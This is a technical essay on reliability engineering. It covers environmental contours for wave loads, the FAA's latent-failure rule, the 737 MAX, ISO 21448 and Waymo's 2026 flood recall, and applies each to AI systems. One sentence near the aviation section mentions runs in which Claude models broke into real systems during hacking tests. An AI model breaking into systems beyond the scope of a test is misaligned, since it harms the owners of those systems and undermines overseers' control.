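The environmental contour method replaces such rules with a curve through combinations of conditions that share a return period. Sverre Haver introduced these curves for wave height and wave period in the 1980s. In 1993, Steven Winterstein and colleagues published the version that most engineers now use, the inverse first-order reliability method. It avoids the unnecessary caution of the earlier curves, according to *Environmental contours as Voronoi cells* (2020).

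Ordinary reliability analysis estimates a given structure's chance of failure. The inverse method starts with an acceptable chance of failure and finds the conditions the structure must survive, so an engineer can draw the contour before anyone has designed the structure. "First-order" means the method treats the boundary between survival and failure as a straight line.

The example below uses a model of wave height and period at one location, which *Deriving environmental contours from highest density regions* (Haselsteiner, Ohlendorf and colleagues, 2017) took from earlier work. The model describes the sea in three-hour stretches called sea states. The wave height h is the "significant" height, roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. The period is the average time between waves.

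**1. Fit a joint distribution.** In this model, the probability that a sea state has waves no higher than h metres is

F(h) = 1 − exp(−((h − 0.8888)/2.776)^1.471)

For a given height, the logarithm of the period follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

μ = 0.1 + 1.489 × h^0.1901

σ = 0.04 + 0.1748 × exp(−0.2243h)

Higher waves therefore tend to have longer periods, and their periods vary less in proportion.

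**2. Choose a probability.** A century contains 100 × 365.25 × 8 = 292,200 sea states, so the target probability is 1 in 292,200, or about 3.4 in a million.

**3. Draw a circle.** The engineer converts height and period into two independent scores, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The height score measures how unusual the height is, and the period score measures how unusual the period is for waves of that height. When the scores are plotted against each other, the probability of a point falling beyond a straight line depends only on the line's distance β from the centre. That probability is 3.4 in a million when β is about 4.50, so the engineer uses this value as the circle's radius.

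**4. Map the circle back.** The highest waves on the contour have a height score of 4.50 and a period score of 0. Their height is

h = 0.8888 + 2.776 × (ln 292,200)^(1/1.471) ≈ 16.4 metres

and their period is e^μ, or 13.9 seconds. An eighth of the way round the circle, towards shorter periods, the scores are 3.18 and −3.18. A sea state exceeds a height score of 3.18 with a probability of 0.00073, which corresponds to 11.5 metres. At that height μ is 2.470 and σ is 0.053, so the period is e^(2.470 − 3.18 × 0.053), or 10.0 seconds.

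**5. Check the structure along the contour.** The last two columns of this table describe an invented platform with a natural period of 8 seconds.

| Height score, period score | Wave height | Wave period | Sway per metre of wave height | Total sway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50, 0 | 16.4 m | 13.9 s | 1 cm | 16 cm |
| 3.18, −3.18 | 11.5 m | 10.0 s | 2 cm | 23 cm |
| 2.25, −3.90 | 8.5 m | 8.0 s | 4 cm | 34 cm |

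The platform sways about twice as far in the 8.5-metre waves as in the 16.4-metre ones. In this model, waves exceed 8.5 metres in about 36 sea states a year, so a designer who checked only wave height would treat them as routine. The combination is rare because of the short period, since waves of that height usually arrive about 10 seconds apart.

Sway also varies between sea states with the same height and period, because one may happen to contain a larger single wave. The Norwegian offshore standard NORSOK therefore recommends designing for the 90th percentile of the largest response in the chosen sea state, or the 95th for accidental conditions.

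Successive sea states are not independent, because a storm lasts for many hours. The example treats them as independent, a simplification that tends to overestimate the extremes and is therefore cautious. Mackay and Hauteclocque (2023) remove this bias in a newer version of the method.

### What falls outside the circle

About 12 sea states a century fall outside a 100-year contour, because the probability that any one sea state falls outside the circle is exp(−β²/2), or about 40 in a million. The method gives a rate of one failure a century only for a structure that fails beyond a single straight line. A structure that also fails just beyond the opposite side of the circle would fail about twice a century.

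An engineer can guard against this by drawing a larger circle, so that only one sea state a century falls outside it. In the example, the radius grows to 5.02 and the highest waves on the contour rise from 16.4 to 18.5 metres. This type of contour becomes more conservative as the number of conditions increases. Mackay and Haselsteiner (2020), in *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours*, calculated that a 50-year contour includes values with individual return periods of 635 years for two conditions and 10,950 years for four. They conclude that choosing the right contour requires some understanding of how the structure fails, which weakens the claim that one contour can serve any structure.

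### Nine teams and the same data

In the benchmarking exercise, Haselsteiner and colleagues gave nine research teams the same records from six sites and asked for contours. At each of the three sites with data on wave height and period, the highest waves on one team's 20-year contour were more than twice as high as on another's. At one site off the US coast, the highest waves ranged from about 5 metres to at least 12, depending on the team. A ship designer who assumes that rolling increases in proportion to wave height would get estimates of rolling that differ by the same factor, depending on whose contour they used.

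The organisers had withheld half of each record. For the site with the widest range, the teams received ten years of data in which the waves never exceeded 7.1 metres. The ten years withheld included four storms with waves above 8 metres, one of which reached 11.8. No method could have inferred those storms from the data provided. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had the same problem when they relied on a short local record of tsunamis.

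The choice of joint distribution seemed to matter more than how the teams drew the contour. The length of the record mattered too. When the organisers drew a 50-year contour from each of 25 single years of data at a North Sea site, some differed from the contour based on all 25 years by up to 8 metres in wave height and 8 metres per second in wind speed. NORSOK specifies at least three years of simultaneous data on wind, waves and current. That may be enough to show that the three do not always peak together, but it looks far too short for estimating a 100-year combination.

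Speers, Randell and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Metocean Environments Associated with Extreme Structural Response*, tested contours against simulated loads. They used records of 2,462 North Sea storms and three simple columns: one uniform, one that takes extra load just above the water, and one that takes extra load near the seabed. For each column, they worked out which sea states would produce the 1,000-year load. None of the contours suited all three columns. Some specified harsher conditions than those that would produce the load, and at least one specified milder conditions.

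They recommend simulating the loads directly, which faster computers now make practical. This seems right for a final design. A contour is still useful earlier, when there is no structure to simulate, or when an engineer has to choose a few conditions to reproduce in a wave tank.

### When the link changes in the tail

A joint distribution can fit ordinary weather well and still be wrong about extremes. One common model links two conditions as a two-dimensional bell curve would, with a fixed correlation. In this model, unless the correlation is perfect, the link fades as the conditions become more extreme. The table shows the effect for a correlation of 0.7.

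| How extreme the first condition is | Chance that the second is at least as extreme |
|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10 | 47% |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 27% |
| Worst 1 in 292,200 | 5% |

If the true chance stayed at 27% even in the most extreme conditions, the joint extreme would be more than five times as frequent as the model predicts. Ten years of records would hardly reveal the mistake, because they contain about 290 sea states from the worst 1 in 100 and most likely none from the worst 1 in 292,200. The opposite mistake, assuming that a link persists when it fades, leads designers to use more steel than the structure needs.

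Statisticians measure this property with the tail dependence coefficient λ, which is the value that the percentages in the right-hand column approach as the first condition becomes more and more extreme. For the bell-curve model, λ is always zero.

Janet Heffernan and Jonathan Tawn devised a method that uses the data to help determine whether the link between two conditions weakens as they become more extreme. It models the second condition using only cases in which the first is already high. Speers and colleagues applied it to the 5% of their storms with the highest waves. That left only about 123 storms from more than 34 years, which is little data even for a good method.

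A changing climate adds an error that longer records cannot correct. Suppose the part of every wave height above 0.9 metres grows by 5% in the worked example. The 100-year wave height rises by only 0.8 metres, but the old 100-year height of 16.4 metres now has a return period of about 42 years. *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) provides a mathematical framework for contours when the statistics change over time, but applying it still requires a forecast of the change.

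### What vehicles, ships and drones have borrowed

Nobody seems to have published an environmental contour for an automated car, ship or drone, but engineers have borrowed parts of the method, mainly for cars. *Application of structural reliability methods for the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Most, Rasch and colleagues, 2023) applies the same family of reliability methods to driving.

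The first step, fitting a joint distribution, is the most developed. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) compares three models using about 18 million real events in which a car ahead braked. Mercedes-Benz customers' cars reported these events, with measurements such as speed, distance and deceleration. On the smaller of the paper's two data sets, the model with the bell-curve link described above typically gave the recorded events less than a tenth of the probability density that the other two models gave them, so it fit poorly even before any extrapolation to rarer events.

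The cars sent a report only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation, and the models include nothing about weather or roads. The models could help estimate how often hard braking coincides with a short gap, but not how often it coincides with fog.

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center argue that experts can hardly write down in advance how conditions such as weather depend on one another. Their method, which they tried on an aviation case, uses recorded conditions to set the boundary of the operating domain. Each recorded condition contributes an "affinity" that is highest at that condition and falls with distance from it. A new condition lies inside the domain if the combined affinity there is high enough. The method can therefore exclude an unfamiliar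 combination of familiar values that separate limits on wind, rain and speed would allow.

However, the resulting boundary has no return period, because the method is designed to give a condition that occurred once the same weight as one that occurred a thousand times. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an "operational envelope" for ships that includes the abilities of human operators and the available fallbacks as well as the conditions. Such an envelope describes what a ship can handle, and a contour would add how often the sea is likely to exceed those limits.

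Separating the environment from the structure may suit AI systems better than offshore structures. A robotaxi company changes its software often, but new software does not change how often storms and power cuts coincide. The company could therefore keep the same contour and repeat only the fifth step for each version.

That step would need more tests for a learned model than for an offshore structure, whose worst response engineers expect to lie on the contour. A learned model may fail under conditions well inside the contour, so the contour would only mark how far out the tests need to go.

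### The records a fleet would need

For a robotaxi fleet facing storms, dark traffic lights and lost data links, a contour would require:

- Simultaneous measurements of all the conditions, at the same place and hour.
- Measurements on a scale, such as millimetres of rain per hour or the share of traffic lights that are dark. The method works most naturally with continuous quantities, and Reichenbächer and colleagues left open how to include discrete ones.
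- Conditions that the company's own software does not influence. The number of cars waiting for remote help belongs to the response, because an update can change it overnight.
- Records from hours when the cars were parked. A company that suspends its service in a blackout stops collecting data in the hours that matter most, so it would need records from weather stations, the electricity grid and the phone networks.
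- A simulation or test of what the fleet does at each chosen point, repeated often enough to show how much the outcome varies.
- Many separate storms and power cuts. If 4,000 cars in one city drive through the same storm, they produce thousands of hours of data but only one independent example of how rain, power and phones fail together.

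## The aviation rule on combinations of failures

Many dangerous combinations in an airliner arise among its own parts rather than from outside conditions such as storms and waves, and one of those parts may have failed weeks before anyone needs it. The US airworthiness rule 25.1309 governs such combinations. In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended it to deal specifically with an unnoticed failure followed by a second one.

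### Severity and permitted frequency

A manufacturer seeking approval for an aircraft lists the aircraft's "failure conditions", such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and ranks them by their effects. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. The definitions below come from the FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and the figures come from its accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

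| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Rough limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

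The rule itself describes probability in words, without figures. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA treats the figures as an aid to judgement and allows a calculated probability to exceed the strictest figure by a factor of about three. But a low calculated probability does not make a condition acceptable if experience suggests it can happen.

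A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one burst tyre could cut two hydraulic lines, the two cuts count as one failure, and multiplying their small probabilities cannot make the design acceptable. Manufacturers therefore search for common causes by examining what sits close together in each zone of the aircraft, what an outside event such as a bird strike could damage, and what mistakes in specification, manufacture or maintenance several parts might share.

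Weather gets similarly strict treatment. If the aircraft is designed to fly in a condition such as cloud, the analyst should usually assume the condition is present, with a probability of 1. For some rarer conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that analysts can use without further justification. These probabilities can be very uncertain. For flights that need a stall warning, the FAA gives an older figure of 1 in 100 and a newer one of 4 in a million, which is 2,500 times lower.

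### Where one in a billion comes from

The target dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

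The number 100 was a convenient assumption, used because adding up the probabilities of every condition had proved impractical. The FAA defends the figure by arguing that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe, and says it is not a target for the accident rate.

Suppose a manufacturer's 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours would have about a 26% chance of occurring at least once, which is high for something nobody expects to happen. A hundred such conditions would cause about 30 accidents. The safety record therefore depends on most conditions being far below the limit, and on the ban on single failures. An AI developer who adopts the same limit also adopts the figures used to derive it, which are Concorde's accident rate and a guess that there are 100 such conditions.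 It would make more sense to repeat the derivation with figures for the system in question.

### One latent failure plus one more

According to the FAA's 2022 proposal, *System Safety Assessments*, two accidents shaped the new requirement. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with an undetected contaminated valve in the system that controls the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy a reverser in flight, and all 223 people on board died. In 1994, a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh after a probable rudder malfunction. Both investigations identified hazards from a latent (undetected) failure combined with one other failure.

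The FAA also found less dramatic cases in its service records. They included a failed fire-extinguisher switch, which would have mattered only if an engine had caught fire, and a failed brake in the system that extends the wing flaps.

The 2024 rule first requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, or otherwise to keep the time they go unnoticed to a minimum. "Significant" means that the failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. If two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show three things:

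1. It is impractical to add more fault tolerance, for example a monitor that reveals the first failure or a backup that makes the second one survivable.
2. Once any one latent failure has occurred, the average probability of catastrophe from all the active failures that could follow is remote, or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour at most.
3. For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

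These conditions apply in addition to the one-in-a-billion limit. They cover what the FAA calls specific risk, meaning the risk on a particular flight that already has a fault, rather than the average risk over all flights.

### How the inspection interval sets the risk

This invented example, modelled loosely on the Lauda Air accident, involves two independent failures, each harmless alone. A safety valve sticks open 4 times per million flight hours, with no sign to the crew. A short circuit that sends the reverser a signal to deploy occurs once per million hours.

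If mechanics check the valve every T hours, the probability that it has stuck by the end of the interval is approximately its failure rate multiplied by T. The probability of catastrophe in the next hour is that result multiplied by the rate of short circuits:

(4/1,000,000 × T) × 1/1,000,000

| Interval between checks | Chance that the valve is stuck by the end | Catastrophes per billion flight hours |
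|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours (every flight) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 250 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 250 | 4 |
| 5,000 hours | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| Never, over a 60,000-hour life | about 1 in 5 | about 210 |

The valve meets the 1-in-1,000 limit only if mechanics check it at least every 250 hours, or about once a month for an aircraft that flies eight hours a day. The average risk over the interval is about half the table's figure, because the valve is as likely to stick late in the interval as early. The FAA's method is cautious because it uses the full interval.

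Although the average risk at 250 hours looks excellent, an aircraft whose valve has stuck faces a risk of 1 in a million per hour, a thousand times the catastrophic limit, and nobody on board knows the valve is stuck. The three conditions limit both how many aircraft are in that state and how dangerous that state is.

The FAA's guidance includes pairs of failures that meet the average limit but still break the rule. In one, the valve-like part also fails 4 times per million hours, mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, and the second failure occurs only once in 10 million hours. Both failures would occur together 0.4 times per billion hours, but up to 1 aircraft in 250 would be flying with the latent failure. In another, mechanics check the latent part every 10 hours, so it is rarely broken, but either of two active failures could cause a catastrophe when it is. Together, those active failures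 occur 3 times per 100,000 hours, which is too often for an aircraft that has already lost its protection.

More frequent checks do not help if the failures are linked. If the event that jammed the valve also caused the short circuit in 1 case out of 100, the reverser would deploy 40 times per billion hours, however frequent the checks. Under the FAA's definition, this would be a single failure, which the rule prohibits.

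### What the manufacturers objected to

The FAA first proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant latent failure, unless the manufacturer proved it impractical. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other failures had to occur before anyone was in danger. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it as a legal requirement only for the two-failure case. It also accepted Garmin's proposal to exempt a latent failure if the system meets the ordinary limits even assuming that failure has already happened. Both changes seem reasonable, and the exemption gives manufacturers a reason to design systems that don't depend on a part that could fail unnoticed.

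The advisory group that developed the two-failure limit wanted it to be "on the order of" 1 in 1,000. The FAA and its Canadian counterpart dissented because a vague limit would defeat its purpose, and the final rule sets a firm limit. Garmin also questioned the cost of extending the requirement to systems that had never had one. The FAA replied that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had adopted nearly the same rule in January 2020, so US manufacturers already had to meet it to sell in Europe. That reply answers the concern about extra cost, but not whether the European rule was worth its cost.

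Canada also wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, citing established practice and consistency with Europe. Its guidance sets the threshold at two deaths, so a failure that kills one person may be classed as only hazardous, which allows it to happen 100 times as often. That threshold suits an airliner with 200 people on board better than a robotaxi, whose worst accidents will often involve a single pedestrian.

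### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading activated MCAS soon after take-off on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Five seconds after the pilots brought the nose back up with their trim switches, MCAS pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

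Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and correct it within seconds. This classification came before any calculation and determined which requirements applied. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so a design that relied on one sensor was acceptable. The later requirement on latent failures would not have applied either.

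The sensor's failure rate seems to have been within the limit. Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the aircraft when regulators grounded them, and the fleet had probably flown about a million hours. Two failures in that time suggest a rate of about 2 per million hours, compared with the 10 per million allowed for a major condition. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 7 per million, which is still within the limit.

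The assumption about the pilots failed, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) explained why in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots reacted when the tailplane moved unexpectedly, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would make it move. In the accidents, the same sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The sensor was therefore a common cause, because it set off the dangerous movement and also distracted and confused the pilots who were supposed to correct it.

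If the failure was catastrophic without the right response, and sensors failed twice per million hours, pilots could get it wrong no more than once in 2,000 times:

2/1,000,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

On the day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the tailplane's electric motor and landed safely. Two of the three crews who faced the problem therefore lost their aircraft. The sample is tiny, but that result is very hard to reconcile with an error rate of 1 in 2,000.

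The aircraft also had a latent failure caused by a design error. An alert meant to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display. Inspection intervals cannot limit a fault like this. The valve calculation assumes that parts start out working and break one at a time, but a design error is present in every affected aircraft from the first flight.

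Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. In its current guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will notice a warning and can act in time, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But the FAA still regards the probability of pilot error as impossible to calculate. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the pilot responds correctly. That may be more honest than inventing an error rate, but a doubtful human response then counts either as certain or as no protection at all.

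Boeing's repair reduced the need to assume that pilots would respond in time. The revised software compares both sensors, does not activate if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once per event. Robotaxi companies that rely on remote staff can similarly either prove that staff will respond in time or design a car that is safe if they do not.

### Parts without a failure rate

The valve calculation needs a failure rate for each part, and a trained neural network has none in this sense. It does not wear out, and it normally makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, so how often it fails depends on how often it encounters inputs it handles wrongly. A rate measured in one city or season may be wrong in the next, and testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one in a billion.

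Ordinary software has no wear-out rate either, so aviation engineers write down what it must do, trace each requirement to the code, and check the result, with more rigour if a failure would be worse. The FAA calls this development assurance. The aviation rule has two ways to establish confidence in a part, failure rates and development assurance. Neither works well for a learned component, which has no wear-out rate and no complete written specification to trace.

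The rule's structure applies to AI systems better than its numbers do. For complicated electronics whose failures are hard to list, the FAA suggests assuming that every failure leads to the worst outcome. A developer could do the same with a learned component by assuming that it will give the most harmful possible output and showing that the rest of the system prevents harm. The developer should also count all copies of one model as a single component, because nobody can show that their errors are independent. Finally, the developer should assign a probability of 1 to any condition inside the operating domain. A robotaxi meant to drive in storms would then have to remain safe if it lost its data link during a storm, however rarely the two coincide.

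The limit on latent failures is useful for faults in the equipment around a model. Suppose someone accidentally leaves a hacking test connected to the internet once a year on average. To keep the probability of an unnoticed open connection below 1 in 1,000, the testers would have to check the connection about every nine hours. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems all lasted longer than that, so a check before each run would not have been enough.

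In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical software, recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler "guards" that engineers can verify by conventional means. Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They contrast their approach with efforts to make the learned component itself trustworthy.

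If a learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and a guard misses one such command in a million, a dangerous command gets through once in a billion hours. A guard that limits how far a program can move an aircraft's tailplane may be simple enough to justify confidence in that miss rate. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards have to perceive the world, which often takes machine learning too. For example, a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them. If fog blinds both the controller and the guard, the two failures count as one under the FAA's definition.

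To reduce this dependence, they suggest different kinds of sensors and models, and dividing the operating domain into small parts where perception is easier to check. Both should help, but a developer would still have to test for independence, as with language models from different suppliers. Their approach is most convincing where a guard can rely on a physical quantity, such as speed, height or distance. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, because no simple instrument can show whether a computer belongs to a stranger.

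### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have started with systems that leave a human in charge. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers two levels, assistance to humans and cooperation between humans and AI, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It adds "learning assurance" to development assurance, which requires evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model performs on new data, all for a defined operating domain. In November 2025, EASA turned this work into a formal proposal and opened a consultation that ran until February 2026.

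The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for developing machine-learning components, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI also proposes to move in steps, and it separates models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. The distinction matters for rule 25.1309 because a model that changes in service is no longer the one the manufacturer assessed.

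Learning assurance can show that a developer covered the operating domain carefully, including the combinations someone thought to list, but it does not produce a failure rate that an analyst could enter in the valve calculation. Starting with AI that assists humans limits the harm from a wrong output only if the human notices the error. A manufacturer that relies on the pilot to catch a model's mistakes should therefore test whether pilots catch the model's actual mistakes while every alarm that the same fault would set off is active.

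## Writing the requirement: ISO 21448 applied to the 2026 robotaxi flood recall

The aviation rule is mainly about parts that break. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater, and nobody has reported a broken part. The car detected the water and slowed down but didn't stop, and the flood swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

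Carmakers have a standard for this kind of failure, ISO 21448. It specifies what to analyse and argue, but carmakers have to write the actual requirement themselves.

### Harm from a car that works as built

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics and software, and assumes that the car's intended behavior is safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cars that have no such fault but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. The shortcoming may be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign it omits, or a performance limit, such as a sensor's range. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse and mistakes involving remote staff, but not cyberattacks.

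A shortcoming does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO uses this term for a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car, and the shortcoming is the system's poor recognition.

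ISO notes that several conditions can build up gradually and trigger the behaviour together, so the definition can cover rare combinations. Another of its examples requires three things at once: a car that steers itself under the driver's supervision takes a wrong path, the driver isn't paying attention, and the camera watching the driver doesn't detect the inattention. An analyst still has to ask whether the conditions share a cause. For instance, low sun might dazzle both the road camera and the one watching the driver.

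### Known and unknown, hazardous or not

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car meets a flooded street and stops, as tests predicted | Area 2: engineers know that the car may drive into a flooded lane on a fast road |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd situation nobody considered, which the car handles anyway | Area 3: nobody can name a current example, but a person lying beside a stationary Zoox car was probably one until 2025 |

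Engineers try to find unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), which makes them known (area 2), and then change the design until the scenarios are no longer hazardous (area 1). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that automates part of this search by laying out scenes in a simulator and flagging any in which the vehicle's navigation breaks a safety limit. The software builds scenes from listed features such as clutter, narrow passages and hidden objects, so it can find rare combinations of those features but not a feature that nobody put in the simulator.

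Area 3 never becomes empty, so the manufacturer also has to argue that the residual risk, the risk left after all the safeguards, is acceptable. That argument needs an acceptance criterion and a validation target, each of which can be a number or a statement. The acceptance criterion is how much risk is tolerable, for example one accident per so many kilometres. The validation target is the test result that would justify believing the car meets that criterion.

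Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's own example, a braking system that might brake for no reason. Such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in some country cover 3 trillion miles a year and have 2 million of these collisions, the average distance between them is

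3,000,000,000,000 / 2,000,000 = 1,500,000 miles

If the system braked needlessly at exactly that rate, it would have only a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 4.5 million test miles without doing so. A clean run of that length would therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the events are independent, which is reasonable for misread road signs but not for floods, because one storm can affect a dozen cars.

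The braking example compares the system with human drivers, but ISO accepts other grounds. A manufacturer may argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as an existing system. The manufacturer chooses among these grounds, which can give quite different limits for the same car.

### What Waymo reported

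In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The road in San Antonio had a speed limit of 40 mph. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 vehicles had the defect, gave production dates from March 2022 to 20 April 2026, and left the field for the cause blank.

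That omission matters because the wording rules out the most obvious explanation, that the car overlooked the water. The software could already identify lanes that might be impassable and respond to them, but its response was too weak on fast roads. Perhaps the designers worried about stopping in front of fast traffic, or perhaps the software needed more certainty before it would stop. The first would be a shortcoming of the specification and the second might be one of performance, and they need different repairs. Waymo gave more detail in a July recall over motorway construction zones, explaining in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that cars might put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or fail to recognise the zone.

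By 20 April, the hazard should have been in area 2. High water had caught another Waymo in San Antonio on 4 April. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* places that incident about two weeks before the second one. Waymo's chronology starts on 20 April and omits the earlier incident. The company may have considered it a different problem, for example because the first car was on a slower road.

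Waymo changed its operations on the day of the second flood and decided on a recall four days later. The interim remedy uses weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This lowers the cars' exposure to flooding, but Waymo describes no change to their weak response once they detect the water.

On 11 May 2026, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo told reporters it was working on "additional software safeguards" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). Press coverage of the floods in November mentions no final remedy.

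### More floods after the recall

| Date | City | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | San Antonio | Two flash flood warnings in force | A car slowed, drove in and ended up in a creek |
| Early May | Austin | Not reported | A car stopped at water that other drivers crossed |
| 20 May | Atlanta | None yet | A car drove into a flooded road and got stuck |
| 18 November | San Francisco | Waymo had tracked the storm for hours | At least five cars got stuck on flooded streets |

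The Austin car made the opposite mistake from the San Antonio car. According to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, it blocked a lane while human drivers passed through the water next to it without trouble.

In Atlanta, more than 2 inches (51 mm) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that debris had clogged the storm drains. Waymo retrieved one empty car and said the storm had delayed "a handful" of others, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). One passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. The fallback of pulling over took the car into a new hazard, as in the Cruise crash.

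San Francisco's storm dropped 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain on the city centre in a day, nearly as much as falls in an average November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had cut the number of cars in service beforehand, then suspended the rest at about 11 am, when some were already in trouble. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Stopping short of the water was right, but the car had no good plan for what to do next. Another passenger waited half an hour before remote staff could move the car to the right-hand lane.

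Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 am, before the next storms arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads."

### Why excluding bad weather is not enough

ISO 21448 allows a manufacturer to deal with a hazard by restricting what the car does, so keeping cars out of floods is a legitimate measure. It also changes the problem. The cars no longer have to cope with deep water, but the company has to learn of the flood before they reach it. For the exclusion to work,

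time to notice + time to decide + time for the cars to leave < time until the first road floods

Claims Journal (2026) reports that the Atlanta car reached the flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. Waymo told AJC that these alerts are only one of its inputs, but evidently none of the others triggered a response soon enough. Clogged drains make the timing of floods harder to predict, because the same rain floods a street sooner when its drains are blocked.

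Early warning doesn't help if the company fails to act on it. According to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, both of San Antonio's warnings were labeled "considerable", and the airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day. Waymo still had a car on a road that could flood. In San Francisco, it acted on the forecast by reducing the fleet rather than withdrawing it.

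The time cars need to reach high ground can matter a lot. Suppose 200 cars are out when the alarm comes, and they finish their trips and reach high ground at a steady rate over 30 minutes. If the first road floods after 10 minutes, 133 cars are still driving. The conditions that end the operating domain may also delay these cars, since rain slows traffic, closed roads force detours, and the nearest parking space may be under water.

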